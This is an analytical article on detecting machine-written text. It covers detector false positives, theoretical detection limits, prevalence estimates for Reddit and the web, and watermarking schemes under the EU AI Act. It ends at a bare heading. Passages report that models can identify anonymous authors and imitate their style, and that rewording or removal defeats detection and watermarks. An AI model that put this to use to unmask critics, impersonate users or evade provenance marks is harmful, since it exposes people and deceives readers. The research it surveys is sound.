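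Later evidence on non-native writers is mixed. Schnell describes a study of essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, in which detectors built for that exam showed no bias against non-native writers, and Ozaman cites a Czech replication that found no systematic bias. The strongest current detectors seem to have mostly solved the problem for English. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon together mislabeled only one human document as machine-written. The human documents came from collections that included 657 essays by learners of English.

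Autistic writers may face a similar bias. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general ones. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged, but the gap remained when the researchers cut a subset of posts to exactly 300 words each (1.7% against 1.2%). The gap is small, but it is consistent with autistic writers' earlier complaints. The researchers could only infer who was autistic from where people posted, and some of the posts date from after 2020 and might be machine-written.

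Their low overall rate is hard to reconcile with Jabarian and Imas's result, in which a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 output wrongly flagged 90% of human passages at a stricter threshold. Different kinds of writing could hardly explain so large a gap. The two teams probably used different versions of the detector or read its scores differently, which is one more reason to check a detector on text known to be written by people before relying on it.

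Recent tests of the commercial detectors are much more reassuring. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from the study's control period, when machine-written pages should have been rare. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for both GPTZero and Pangram on admissions essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counted as a detection. The rates rose considerably when "mixed" verdicts counted too.

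The harder cases today are texts that a person wrote and a machine then polished. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals. After a language model had improved the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. These flags correctly identify that a machine changed the wording, but they become false accusations if a university, or a regulator reading public comments, takes them to mean that the author had nothing to say.

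### The theoretical limit

Some error is unavoidable whatever the method. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a person writes the text x, and P_A(x) the probability that a machine writes it. The total variation between them, TV, is half the sum of the differences |P_H(x) − P_A(x)| over every possible text. It is 0 if people and machines write each text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. On an imaginary forum with only three possible comments, the sum might look like this:

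| Comment | P_H | P_A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, that worked." | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "Great point, and I'd add one thing." | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "It depends on your setup." | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The differences add up to 0.6, so TV is 0.3.

In 2023 Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues showed that no detector can beat this limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between a machine's chance of writing a text in the set and a person's chance of doing so. A detector flags one such set, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. The true-positive rate also can never exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve of true-positive rate plotted against false-positive rate, and the formula gives the area under the highest curve that these two limits allow. With TV at 0.3, that area is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755.

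That figure is a ceiling, and the best possible detector may fall well short of it. On the three-comment forum it reaches only about 0.66. An AUROC of 0.755 can still be useful to many moderators. The best detector reaches it only when 30% of the machine's texts are ones that no person would ever write, and a detector could catch all of those without any false accusations.

Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that detection would get harder as models learned to write more like people and TV shrank. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied that more text raises TV as long as some difference remains. Suppose that 65% of a bot's comments have some stylistic habit, that 35% of a person's do, and that nothing else distinguishes them. TV for one comment is 0.3, and the best detector is wrong 35% of the time. A detector that has 25 independent comments from the same account, and checks whether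 most of them have the habit, is wrong only 6% of the time. TV is then about 0.88, and the limit on AUROC is 0.99. This is why Trokhymovych and colleagues got much better results by averaging scores over an account.

Extra text does not always help, though, and Schnell points out that no single distribution of human writing exists. A lawyer, a teenager and a person writing in a second language each have their own P_H, and every model and prompt has its own P_A. A detector for a public forum has to separate all the human distributions from all the machine ones. Detection can also require a lot of text. Janga and Zhan show that for methods that average a score over tokens, halving the gap between the average human and machine scores quadruples the text needed. For a detector that uses only log-likelihood, they estimate that catching 80% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate would take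 about 1,100 tokens, or roughly 800 words.

Rewording a machine-written text weakens detection in general, by moving the text closer to what people write.

### What current detectors can do

For long texts from current models, the pessimistic prediction has so far been wrong. In the December 2026 tests, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, with almost no false positives. A detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine texts, so the TV in these tests was at least about 0.97.

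Language models have become better at detecting machine-written text. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same prompt, which asked for quoted evidence and then an estimate of how much of the text a machine wrote. On a smaller sample that included machine-polished texts, accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. A general-purpose model can also be cheaper than a specialist one. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, while Pangram cost $376 at its standard price.

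They also asked the models whether a person or a machine had come up with the ideas. When a model had written or polished a person's ideas, Fable 5.2 correctly credited them to a human 99% of the time. This could in principle protect someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a sincere complaint. It would help less against a campaign, because a lobbyist who gives a model a list of talking points has also supplied human ideas, and no detector can tell from the text whether the supposed author agrees with them.

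All these results come from texts much longer than most comments, and less is known about how well detectors work on comments. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false-positive rate of 0.01% for questions and answers on social media, but adds that the detector works best on complete sentences and on more than a couple of hundred words. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 machine-written ones, including Reddit posts, and neither made a mistake. Finding no errors in 200 texts is still compatible with a true error rate of 1.5%, and posts are usually longer than comments. A typical comment is shorter than Pangram's minimum, so Pangram, the most accurate commercial detector, gives no verdict on it.

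The limit on AUROC can also be used to estimate how much evidence short messages contain. The best classifier that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained reached 0.92 on messages under 50 characters, which is possible only if the total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine messages is at least 0.6. Even very short messages in their data therefore differed a good deal from the machine's imitations, at least for a classifier trained on many examples of both. It is uncertain how much of that difference would remain with another model, prompt or forum, since the same classifiers did far worse on single messages from real Twitter bots.

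### Naming the human author

Models that detect machine text can also often identify who wrote a human text. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 one recent Reddit comment at a time and asked for the author's username. The model had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing, and the comments were newer than its training data. It named the right account for 31% of the comments. Accuracy was 2% for people who had not been active in that subreddit over the previous year, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts and comments there, and 69% for those with more than 500. It also varied by subject, from 79% in r/cpp, a forum about the C++ programming language, to 13% in r/AskAnthropology.

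This is probably because the model's training data included these people's earlier comments. The researchers tested this by showing models only a username and asking them to rate how familiar it was from 0 to 3. For Opus 5.5, that rating was a better predictor of which accounts it could identify than the accounts' posting activity was.

A Reddit comment already shows a username, so naming the account reveals nothing by itself. The danger is to people who write elsewhere without that name, for example from a throwaway account, in an anonymous consultation response, or in a leak to a journalist. The Reddit test does not measure this danger directly. The 2% figure for people with no recent activity in a subreddit suggests that leaving one's usual community gives some protection, although many of those people may have posted little anywhere.

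A more worrying result in the same paper is that Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public, so the model must have identified the reviewers from what it had learned elsewhere. A review's specialized subject greatly narrows the list of possible authors, but so does the subject of a comment on a technical forum or a detailed objection to a planning proposal.

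Fable 5.2's stated confidence makes its answers easier to misuse. When it reported confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so someone trying to identify a critic could ignore the less confident guesses and act on the rest. About one in eight of the guesses they acted on would name the wrong person.

Active users can do little to protect themselves. Deleting old comments does not remove them from models that have already trained on them. Having another model reword new comments reduced Opus 5.5's success on Reddit only from 17% to 10%. AI companies could do more by making their models refuse. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used the ordinary programming interface, and for 323 when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

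Knowing how someone writes also makes it possible to imitate them. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 the names of 565 Reddit accounts and asked it to write two comments in the style of each. It then attributed at least one of its own imitations to the target account for 45% of the accounts that it both claimed to know and could identify from real comments. Only the model judged these imitations, so it is unclear whether they would fool people who know the account.

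## How much of Reddit and the web is machine-written

Published estimates of how much of Reddit and the web is machine-written range from about 1% to more than 30%. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted and whether they corrected for their detector's errors. A detector that cannot prove who wrote a particular comment may still give a fair estimate over a million comments, because researchers can correct the total if they know how many flags are likely to be wrong, even if they don't know which ones.

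### Correcting the flagged share

If the prevalence is p, a detector with true-positive rate T and false-positive rate F flags a share pT + (1 − p)F of all comments. Solving for p gives the true share. Studies of prevalence usually write the result using sensitivity, another name for T, and specificity, which is 1 − F:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

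Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 3% of comments, the true machine-written share is 0.02 / 0.79, or about 2.5%. Out of 10,000 comments, about 253 are machine-written. The detector catches about 203 of them and wrongly flags about 97 human comments, for a total of 300 flags.

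A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human text will flag about 1% of comments on a forum where nobody has ever used a language model. If it flags only 1% of comments, correcting for false positives therefore gives an estimate of zero. A flagged share below the false-positive rate gives a negative estimate, which means the false-positive rate was measured on the wrong kind of text.

| Share flagged | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 99% | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 98% | Sensitivity 60%, specificity 99% |
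|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | Below zero | 0% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 36.7% | 35.9% | 49.2% |

When machine-written text is rare, as it mostly is on Reddit, misjudging a detector's specificity by one percentage point can halve the estimate. On the web, where such text is now common, that error hardly matters, and the main worry is how much machine-written text the detector misses.

### Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024

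Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector partly on social media text and ran it on 982,440 Reddit comments. It flagged 1.31% of comments from the start of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 2.45% of those from July 2024. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, cite the later figure as an estimate that around 2.5% of Reddit posts were AI-generated, but it is the share the detector flagged, not corrected for the detector's errors.

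Sun and colleagues also ran the detector on human text from Reddit, and it wrongly flagged 1.70%. If it catches 98% of machine-written comments, which is about its accuracy on their benchmark, the corrected share for July 2024 is (2.45 − 1.70) / (98 − 1.70), or 0.8%. The same calculation for January 2022 gives a negative number, so 1.70% is probably a little high for these comments. Using the January 2022 figure as the false-positive rate instead raises the July 2024 share to about 1.2%. The detector could well do worse on real comments than on the benchmark, but it would have to miss two-thirds of the machine-written ones for the true share to reach 2.45%.

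The correction barely changes the results for the other two sites in the study. On the blogging site Medium, the flagged share rose from 1.77% to 37.03% by October 2024, or 36.6% after correction. The question-and-answer site Quora ended at 38.95%.

La Cava and colleagues collected about 38 million comments posted in 51 large subreddits between January 2022 and December 2024 to see where on Reddit machine-written text appeared. They kept the nine million comments that had at least 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, and scored them with Fast-DetectGPT, which compares a text's words with the alternatives a language model would expect. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the estimated probability was at least 99%. They found little machine-written text overall, but much more in some subreddits in certain months.

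| Type of subreddit | Share of the comments scored | Share of the comments flagged | Highest flagged share in any month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 18% | 30% | 6.3% (r/askscience, July 2023) |
| Social support | 50% | 27% | 7.7% (r/malefashionadvice, July 2023) |
| Discussion | 16% | 21% | 1.3% (r/politics, September 2023) |
| Identity | 7% | 18% | 8.5% (r/teenagers, February 2023) |
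| Chit-chat | 9% | 5% | 3.1% (r/funny, May 2023) |

One study of Reddit concludes that machine-written text was more common in subreddits for technical knowledge and social support, but its figures support only the claim about technical knowledge. Social support subreddits accounted for half of the comments scored but only about a quarter of those flagged as machine-written, so a comment there was about half as likely as average to be flagged. Forums such as r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth had almost no flagged comments.

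The highest peak, in r/teenagers, is the most doubtful. In most subreddits the detector flagged little text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which suggests that it produced few false positives. In r/teenagers it was already flagging comments by then. The researchers read some of these, found repetitive text without punctuation, and attributed it to crude early generators. But language models predict repetition easily, so Fast-DetectGPT might equally flag a teenager pasting the same phrase many times.

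Nobody knows how far the strict threshold undercounts machine-written text. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the estimate, which La Cava and colleagues take as a sign that the true share is higher than they report. That is likely, but some of the extra flags must be errors, and the formula cannot show how many without a false-positive rate at each threshold.

In a typical month, no more than about 2% of active users posted any flagged comments, and roughly 10 to 40% of those users' comments were flagged. They may be a small group of habitual chatbot users, but the high rates are partly due to how few comments some of them wrote. A person who wrote five long comments and used a chatbot for one of them has a rate of 20%.

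Readers did not seem to mind the flagged comments. The researchers compared votes (upvotes minus downvotes) on flagged and unflagged comments in 102 cases, each covering one subreddit in one month with at least 50 comments of each kind. They found no consistent difference in 76 cases. Flagged comments did better in 25 of the other 26, ten of them from a relationship advice forum, and worse only in r/worldnews in June 2023.

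That comparison matched comments only by subreddit and month. The flagged comments were longer, by about 75 words on average in the social support subreddits. A long answer posted early in a busy thread would probably collect more votes whoever wrote it. The result is therefore good evidence that voters did not punish machine-written comments, but weak evidence that they preferred them.

### Comparing communities instead of counting comments

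*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* avoids the problem of false positives another way, by not estimating the share of machine-written posts. It examines whether people stopped asking strangers for advice once a chatbot could answer. The number of posts had not fallen, but machine-written posts might have been making up for a drop in posts by people.

They compared informational subreddits, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with hobby subreddits, such as r/knitting. For each group they calculated how much the average detector score changed between 2021–22 and 2024–25, then subtracted the hobby group's change from the informational group's. Any bias the detector has against some kind of writer is present in both periods and cancels out. To convert the difference in scores into a share of documents, they divided it by the gap in score between human text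 and machine text they had generated.

Machine-written posts increased by about 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational subreddits. It would have taken an increase of 5.1 points to hide the smallest decline in posting that earlier research reported for Reddit. The estimate is below that, but the confidence interval extends past 5.1 points for three of the four models used for calibration.

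In the 223,775 comments they scored, the rise was no faster in informational subreddits. The difference was −0.5 points (confidence interval −3.0 to +2.2) with the detector Binoculars, calibrated on replies from GPT-4o. La Cava and colleagues found high rates in information-seeking subreddits, but they sorted subreddits differently. r/askscience, which had the highest peak in their group, is in a separate group of six "curiosity" subreddits here. The estimates for comments in that separate group were higher, about 2 points with Binoculars and 6 with Fast-DetectGPT, but six subreddits are too few to conclude much.

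If chatbot answers became equally common in legal advice and in knitting, the method would show a difference of zero. It also misses replies from models that the detectors fail to recognize. The results are evidence of where machine-written text accumulated, but not of how much there was.

### What Pangram's users saw in 2026

The most recent figures for Reddit come from Pangram, which sells the detector that produced them. In April 2026 the company released a browser extension that checks posts as the user scrolls past them. Some users agreed to share their results, and in July Pangram published an analysis of 1,002,627 posts from five sites. Pangram counted each post once and left out posts under 50 words.

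Reddit had the lowest share of machine-written text of the five sites, at 4.4%, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. Pangram flagged 11.6% of opening posts as machine-written and classified 98.1% of replies as human. Opening posts tend to be longer than replies, and 13% of Reddit items over 250 words were fully machine-written, compared with 3% of those with 50 to 250 words, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. Even after controlling for length, Pangram found opening posts 5.25 times as likely as replies to be machine-written.

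By the correction formula, the figure for opening posts is more reliable than the figure for replies. Pangram puts its false-positive rate at 0.01%, which would make nearly all its flags correct. If the true rate on Reddit were 1%, about half of the flagged replies would be errors, but the figure for opening posts would fall only to about 11%. The gap between posts and replies would then be even wider. Such a gap also fits the comparison of informational and hobby subreddits, which found a difference in posts but none in comments.

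Pangram's explanation is that Reddit's spam rules catch accounts that post replies in bulk, but not people who occasionally publish a machine-written post. Advertising is probably a factor too. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* notes that companies promote their products on Reddit because AI search tools draw on the site, and an opening post is the natural place for an advertisement.

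Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install such an extension are more likely to mute or block accounts that post machine-written text. (404 Media disclosed that Pangram used to advertise with it.) His argument is reasonable for sites where users choose whom to follow, but less convincing for Reddit, where people mostly follow subreddits and the extension's users may spend more time than average in forums about technology or writing. Nobody has compared these users with ordinary Reddit users.

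The other sites show how much the setting matters. On LinkedIn, where people post under their real names to impress employers and clients, 41% of items over 250 words were fully machine-written. LinkedIn also had an AI writing tool built into its posting box for years. When Pangram controlled for length, LinkedIn comments were slightly more likely than posts to be machine-written, so Reddit's pattern of human replies may not hold for comment threads elsewhere.

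### Two estimates for the web

Two studies published in 2026 measured how much of the web is machine-written, and their main figures were 10% and 24%. Both used web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers also use to train language models.

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram, Pangram's free detection model, on about 490,000 English-language pages collected since 2021. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, the model flagged 10%. Many pages in the archive were published before ChatGPT's release, and among those published after it, the share was over a third.

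*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The study analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. For each crawl, it sorted websites into six tiers by the number of links they receive and the importance of the linking sites, drew about 20,000 sites from across the tiers, and picked random pages from each site. It ran the detector Open Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on those with English text. A statistical model then estimated the detectors' errors together with the true share of pages with AI text, treating flags on pages from before 2022 as false positives, and weighted the results to match the whole archive.

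The 10% and 24% estimates disagree more than they appear to, because Pew sampled only English pages. The other team's estimate is 32.8% for English pages and 17.0% for pages with no English, so the like-for-like gap is more than threefold. Several things contribute to it.

Pew did not correct its estimate for detector errors. Its detector, Open Pangram, flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, when very few were machine-written, and caught about 72.5% of fully machine-written English text on benchmarks outside its training data. With those two rates, the formula raises Pew's 10% only to about 12.6%, so most of the gap must come from elsewhere.

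Different definitions probably explain much of the rest of the difference. Pew counted pages that AI had written or "substantially edited", while the other team counted any page with AI-generated or AI-edited text. Both used Open Pangram on the same archive, but it flagged 4.5% of the other team's English pages from before 2022. Pew therefore almost certainly set a stricter cutoff. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Pew's 10% and the other team's 32.8% would agree if Pew's cutoff caught only about 28% of the pages that the other team counts. That is plausible if many of those pages are human text that a chatbot tidied up.

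Sampling matters less, because both studies aimed to describe the whole archive. Pew did this with a random sample, and the second study did it by weighting. The second study excluded pages with under 500 characters of text, which are less likely to be machine-written if the pattern for longer pages holds. Among the pages it kept, the machine-written share was 15% for those under 150 words and 30% for those with 300 or more.

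The larger estimate depends more heavily on its assumptions. Its 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability under the model, is 22.9 to 24.4%, but this is probably too narrow. Binoculars was barely better than chance on web pages, so nearly all the information comes from Open Pangram. If that detector has become better or worse at recognizing machine-written pages since 2022, the effect on the data would look the same as a change in the number of such pages, so the model has to assume that any change in the detector was small. Outside English, the detector caught only 36% of machine-written benchmark texts, so each correct flag represents nearly three machine-written pages. Pew's 10% is best taken as close to a minimum for pages that a machine mostly wrote, and 33% as a rough estimate for English pages where a machine contributed to the wording.

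The two studies agree on the trend. The 2026 team found that the share of pages with machine-written text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then. Bestvater and colleagues have some evidence that does not depend on a detector. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes are about twice as frequent as in 2023, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" has nearly tripled, though it is still rare. Some of the increase may come from people picking up the habits of the chatbots they read.

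### Where on the web the growth is

Sites that few others link to account for most of the increase. The two lowest tiers contain 99% of sites and about 70% of pages, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* attributes 79% of the growth since December 2021 to them. Its examples include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor, businesses that need text for their pages but don't employ anyone to write it.

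Growth in machine-written text is concentrated in the lower tiers of sites, but this is easy to exaggerate, since sites with 70% of the pages would account for 70% of the growth even if the text spread evenly. The machine-written share of pages rose by 24 points in the two lowest tiers and by 16 points in the others. By August 2026 it was 27.5% in the lowest tier and 11.6% in the highest, which includes Harvard, the Internet Archive and the Financial Times. About 30% of pages on .com sites were machine-written, compared with about 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

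Someone browsing the web probably sees less machine-written text than these averages suggest, because links and search results tend to lead to well-connected sites. A program that copies pages in bulk collects more of it.

### Which figures describe discussion

None of the web figures measures online discussion. Common Crawl cannot collect pages behind a login or on sites that block it, which excludes many of the large social platforms. The 500-character minimum excludes a comment or review that stands alone on a page. A thread of comments can be long enough to qualify, but the detector classifies the page as a whole and might miss a single machine-written reply among forty human ones. The team says its estimates do not apply to social platforms, so "a quarter of the web" is not a reason to suspect that a quarter of commenters are posting machine-written text.

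The Reddit studies measure discussion, but mostly its longer contributions. La Cava and colleagues discarded three-quarters of their comments as too short, and Pangram left out everything under 50 words. The comparison of informational and hobby subreddits set a minimum of 200 characters, which excluded more than half of the informational comments and nearly three-quarters of the hobby ones.

Short comments are probably machine-written less often than long ones, since people seldom ask a chatbot for a five-word reply. Pangram's figures by length also support this. But a spammer's bot can post short comments as easily as long ones, and detectors cannot reliably identify the short ones.

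## Watermarks, from the green list to the European marking rule

A detector that has only the text depends on how a model happens to write, and a short comment gives it little evidence. The company that runs the model, unlike outsiders, can deliberately add a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but anyone with the secret key can test for. Google researchers described one in 2011 as a way to keep their own machine translations out of their training data.

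### Google's marked translations

Around 2011, translation systems learned from pairs of documents, collected from the web, that gave the same text in two languages. Many of those documents were themselves machine translations. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011), Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues looked for pages whose source code showed that the site used an automatic translation plug-in. Such pages supplied 50.6% of the Tagalog text they had paired with English, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician. A system that learned from these pages would reinforce the errors of its earlier versions, a problem that came back with language models.

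Their scheme relies on the fact that a sentence usually has several good translations:

1. The system produces 100 candidate translations of each sentence.
2. A secret hash function turns each candidate into a string of bits that looks random, such as 01101101.
3. The system publishes a candidate with many 1s, after weighing the extra 1s against any loss of quality.
4. To test a document, Google hashes its sentences and counts the 1s. In a text that the system did not produce, about half of the bits should be 1s.

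A test set to flag 5% of unmarked text caught 85% of the marked text on French documents. The watermark lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 0.2%.

Editing one word completely changes the hash of a whole sentence, so they also tried hashing every run of three to five words. An edit then affects only the runs that contain it, but the share caught fell to 77%. Hashing single words did not work at all, because the same word always gets the same bits and a few common words make up much of any text. If those words happened to have many 1s, ordinary French looked marked.

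### The green list

In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a watermark for language models that most later work starts from. It acts on each token as the model writes:

1. The program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator. The same token and key always produce the same numbers.
2. With those numbers it splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list.
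3. It adds a fixed amount δ to the model's raw score for every green token, then picks the next token as usual.
4. It repeats the process with the new token, which gives a different split.

If the green tokens together had probability p before the boost, they have probability pe^δ / (pe^δ + 1 − p) after it. With δ at 0.85, an even split between green and red becomes 70 to 30. But a red word that had a probability of 99% still has about 98%, so the boost rarely produces a wrong word where only one fits.

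The tester needs the key but not the model. For each token in a text, the tester rebuilds the green list from the token before it and checks whether the token is on it. The score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens tested, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Somebody who writes without the key should hit green about γT times by luck, and √(Tγ(1 − γ)) is the standard deviation of that count. The score therefore measures how many standard deviations the text lies above what luck would produce.

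Suppose γ is 0.5 and a text of 200 tokens contains 140 green ones. An unmarked text of that length would contain about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so z is 5.7. Roughly one unmarked text in 100 million would score that high.

At the same 70% rate, a marked comment of 30 tokens, or about 22 words, has 21 green tokens. An unmarked comment of that length has 15 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so z is only 2.2, and about 2% of unmarked comments would have at least 21. To wrongly flag fewer than 1% of unmarked comments, a moderator would have to require at least 22 green tokens, and would then catch only 43% of the marked ones.

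At a constant green rate, z grows with the square root of the length, so doubling it takes four times as much text.

### Marks that leave the probabilities alone

The green list makes some words more likely than the model alone would. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a method that avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness used to pick each word.

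For each possible next token i, the key and the preceding text determine a number u_i between 0 and 1. The program picks the token with the largest value of u_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the probability the model gives token i.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates schemes of this type with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. If the key yields 0.3 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey", their values are 0.13 and 0.57, and the program chooses "grey" because its value is higher. In another sentence the key yields different numbers, and the program may choose "overcast".

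Over many sentences, "overcast" wins exactly 60% of the time. Any token j's value is below x with probability x^(p_j), so all of token i's rivals are below x with probability x^(1 − p_i). The chance that token i wins is the integral of p_i x^(p_i − 1) · x^(1 − p_i) from 0 to 1, which is p_i. A reader without the key sees the same distribution of text as if there were no watermark.

The tester recalculates u for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − u). The average is 1 per token in unmarked text and higher in marked text, because the winning token usually had a high u. In marked text, a token to which the model gave probability 1/k has an expected score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is 1.5 for one of two equally likely words and 2.9 for one of ten. A word that the model was certain to write, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", has an expected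 score of 1, the same as in unmarked text, so it provides no evidence of a watermark.

A drawback of the method is that if the key and the preceding text determine every choice, the same prompt always produces the same answer, unless the program varies the numbers.

#### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind published its own scheme, SynthID-Text, in the journal *Nature* in 2024. It picks each token through a knockout tournament:

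1. The program draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, and the same word can come up more than once.
2. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a score, which in the simplest version is 0 or 1.
3. The program pairs off the candidates. The one with the higher score advances, and a coin flip settles ties.
4. The survivors get new scores for the next round, until one token is left.

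In a single round between two candidates, each looks equally likely to win to anyone without the key, so the winner has the same distribution as one ordinary draw. If the candidates are different words, the winner's score under the key is 1 in three cases out of four. When the model is choosing between two equally likely words, the candidates differ half the time and the winner's average score is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text or for a word the model was certain to write. More rounds strengthen the signal. Google can also run the tournament in a stronger setting that does change the model's probabilities.

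Google tested whether the watermark affected quality by adding it to some responses from its chatbot, Gemini. Across nearly 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked answers. People who compared answers side by side saw no difference either. This is strong evidence that users do not notice the mark, though *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that Google ran the test itself and published only totals. The ratings also don't measure how often Google could have found the mark after people edited and posted the answers.

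Nemecek and colleagues ran Google's published watermarking code on two models that anyone can download. On prose, the watermark changed the measured quality no more than a new random seed did. Some people had been especially worried that the watermark would damage their code. One model lost three points of correctness on code and the other lost nothing measurable, but the detector did barely better than chance, since code carries the least watermark of any kind of text.

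### The European marking rule

OpenAI built a text watermark but did not release it, and in 2024 it explained why. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the company argued that people could remove the mark, that even a low false-positive rate would produce many wrong flags at its scale, and that the watermark would disproportionately burden non-native speakers who rely on AI to write. Two years later, a law in Europe required AI-generated text to be marked despite these objections.

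Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format so that it can be detected as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Ball (2026) reports in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a later regulation gave systems already on the European market until 2 December to comply. By August, about 190 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code of practice. The code accepts watermarking as one way to comply and commits its signatories to providing a means of detection.

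Under the Act, providers must make their systems' output recognizable, while organizations that use those systems to publish have separate disclosure duties (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*). A person posting on a forum is unlikely to add a label, so in practice a forum would depend on the provider's mark.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide because, it says, it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the supported models, which by early December included the newest ones and many released before August. For six of the older models, the mark may be missing if a developer changes certain sampling settings.

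OpenAI announced its plans on 5 October. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". OpenAI's method, textGrain, resembles Aaronson's, but it caps how much of each choice the key may determine. The cap is a fixed fraction of the choice's entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is. A choice between two equally likely words has one bit of entropy. With a cap of half a bit, the program would pick the key's favored word about 89% of the time instead of always. Answers to the same prompt would then vary more, but each word would carry less evidence of the watermark. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) confirms the second effect.

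| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Text with a mark by default | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU |
| Text with a mark if the customer asks | None (the mark is always on) | Output that developers generate through OpenAI's programming interface, in any country |
| Who can run the test | Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools, civil society groups and some businesses, on application | Researchers and expert organizations that OpenAI approves case by case |

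This leaves large gaps for the kinds of discussion covered so far. If a campaign firm used OpenAI's programming interface to write letters to a Californian regulator, the letters would carry no mark unless the firm chose to include one. If an American asked ChatGPT to write a public comment, the comment would also be unmarked, although the same request to a current Claude model would produce marked text.

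The mark also appears on text that the Act doesn't require a provider to mark. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes that the Act exempts text that a model has only proofread, and that a publisher can still put out a fully AI-written article without a label. In practice, proofreading is a smaller problem than translation. If Claude corrects a few commas, almost all the words are still the author's, and Anthropic says the corrections may be too few to register. When Claude translates, it chooses every word, so somebody who writes a comment in Polish and has Claude put it into English will post text with a full-strength mark, although every idea in it is their own.

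### Who can run the test

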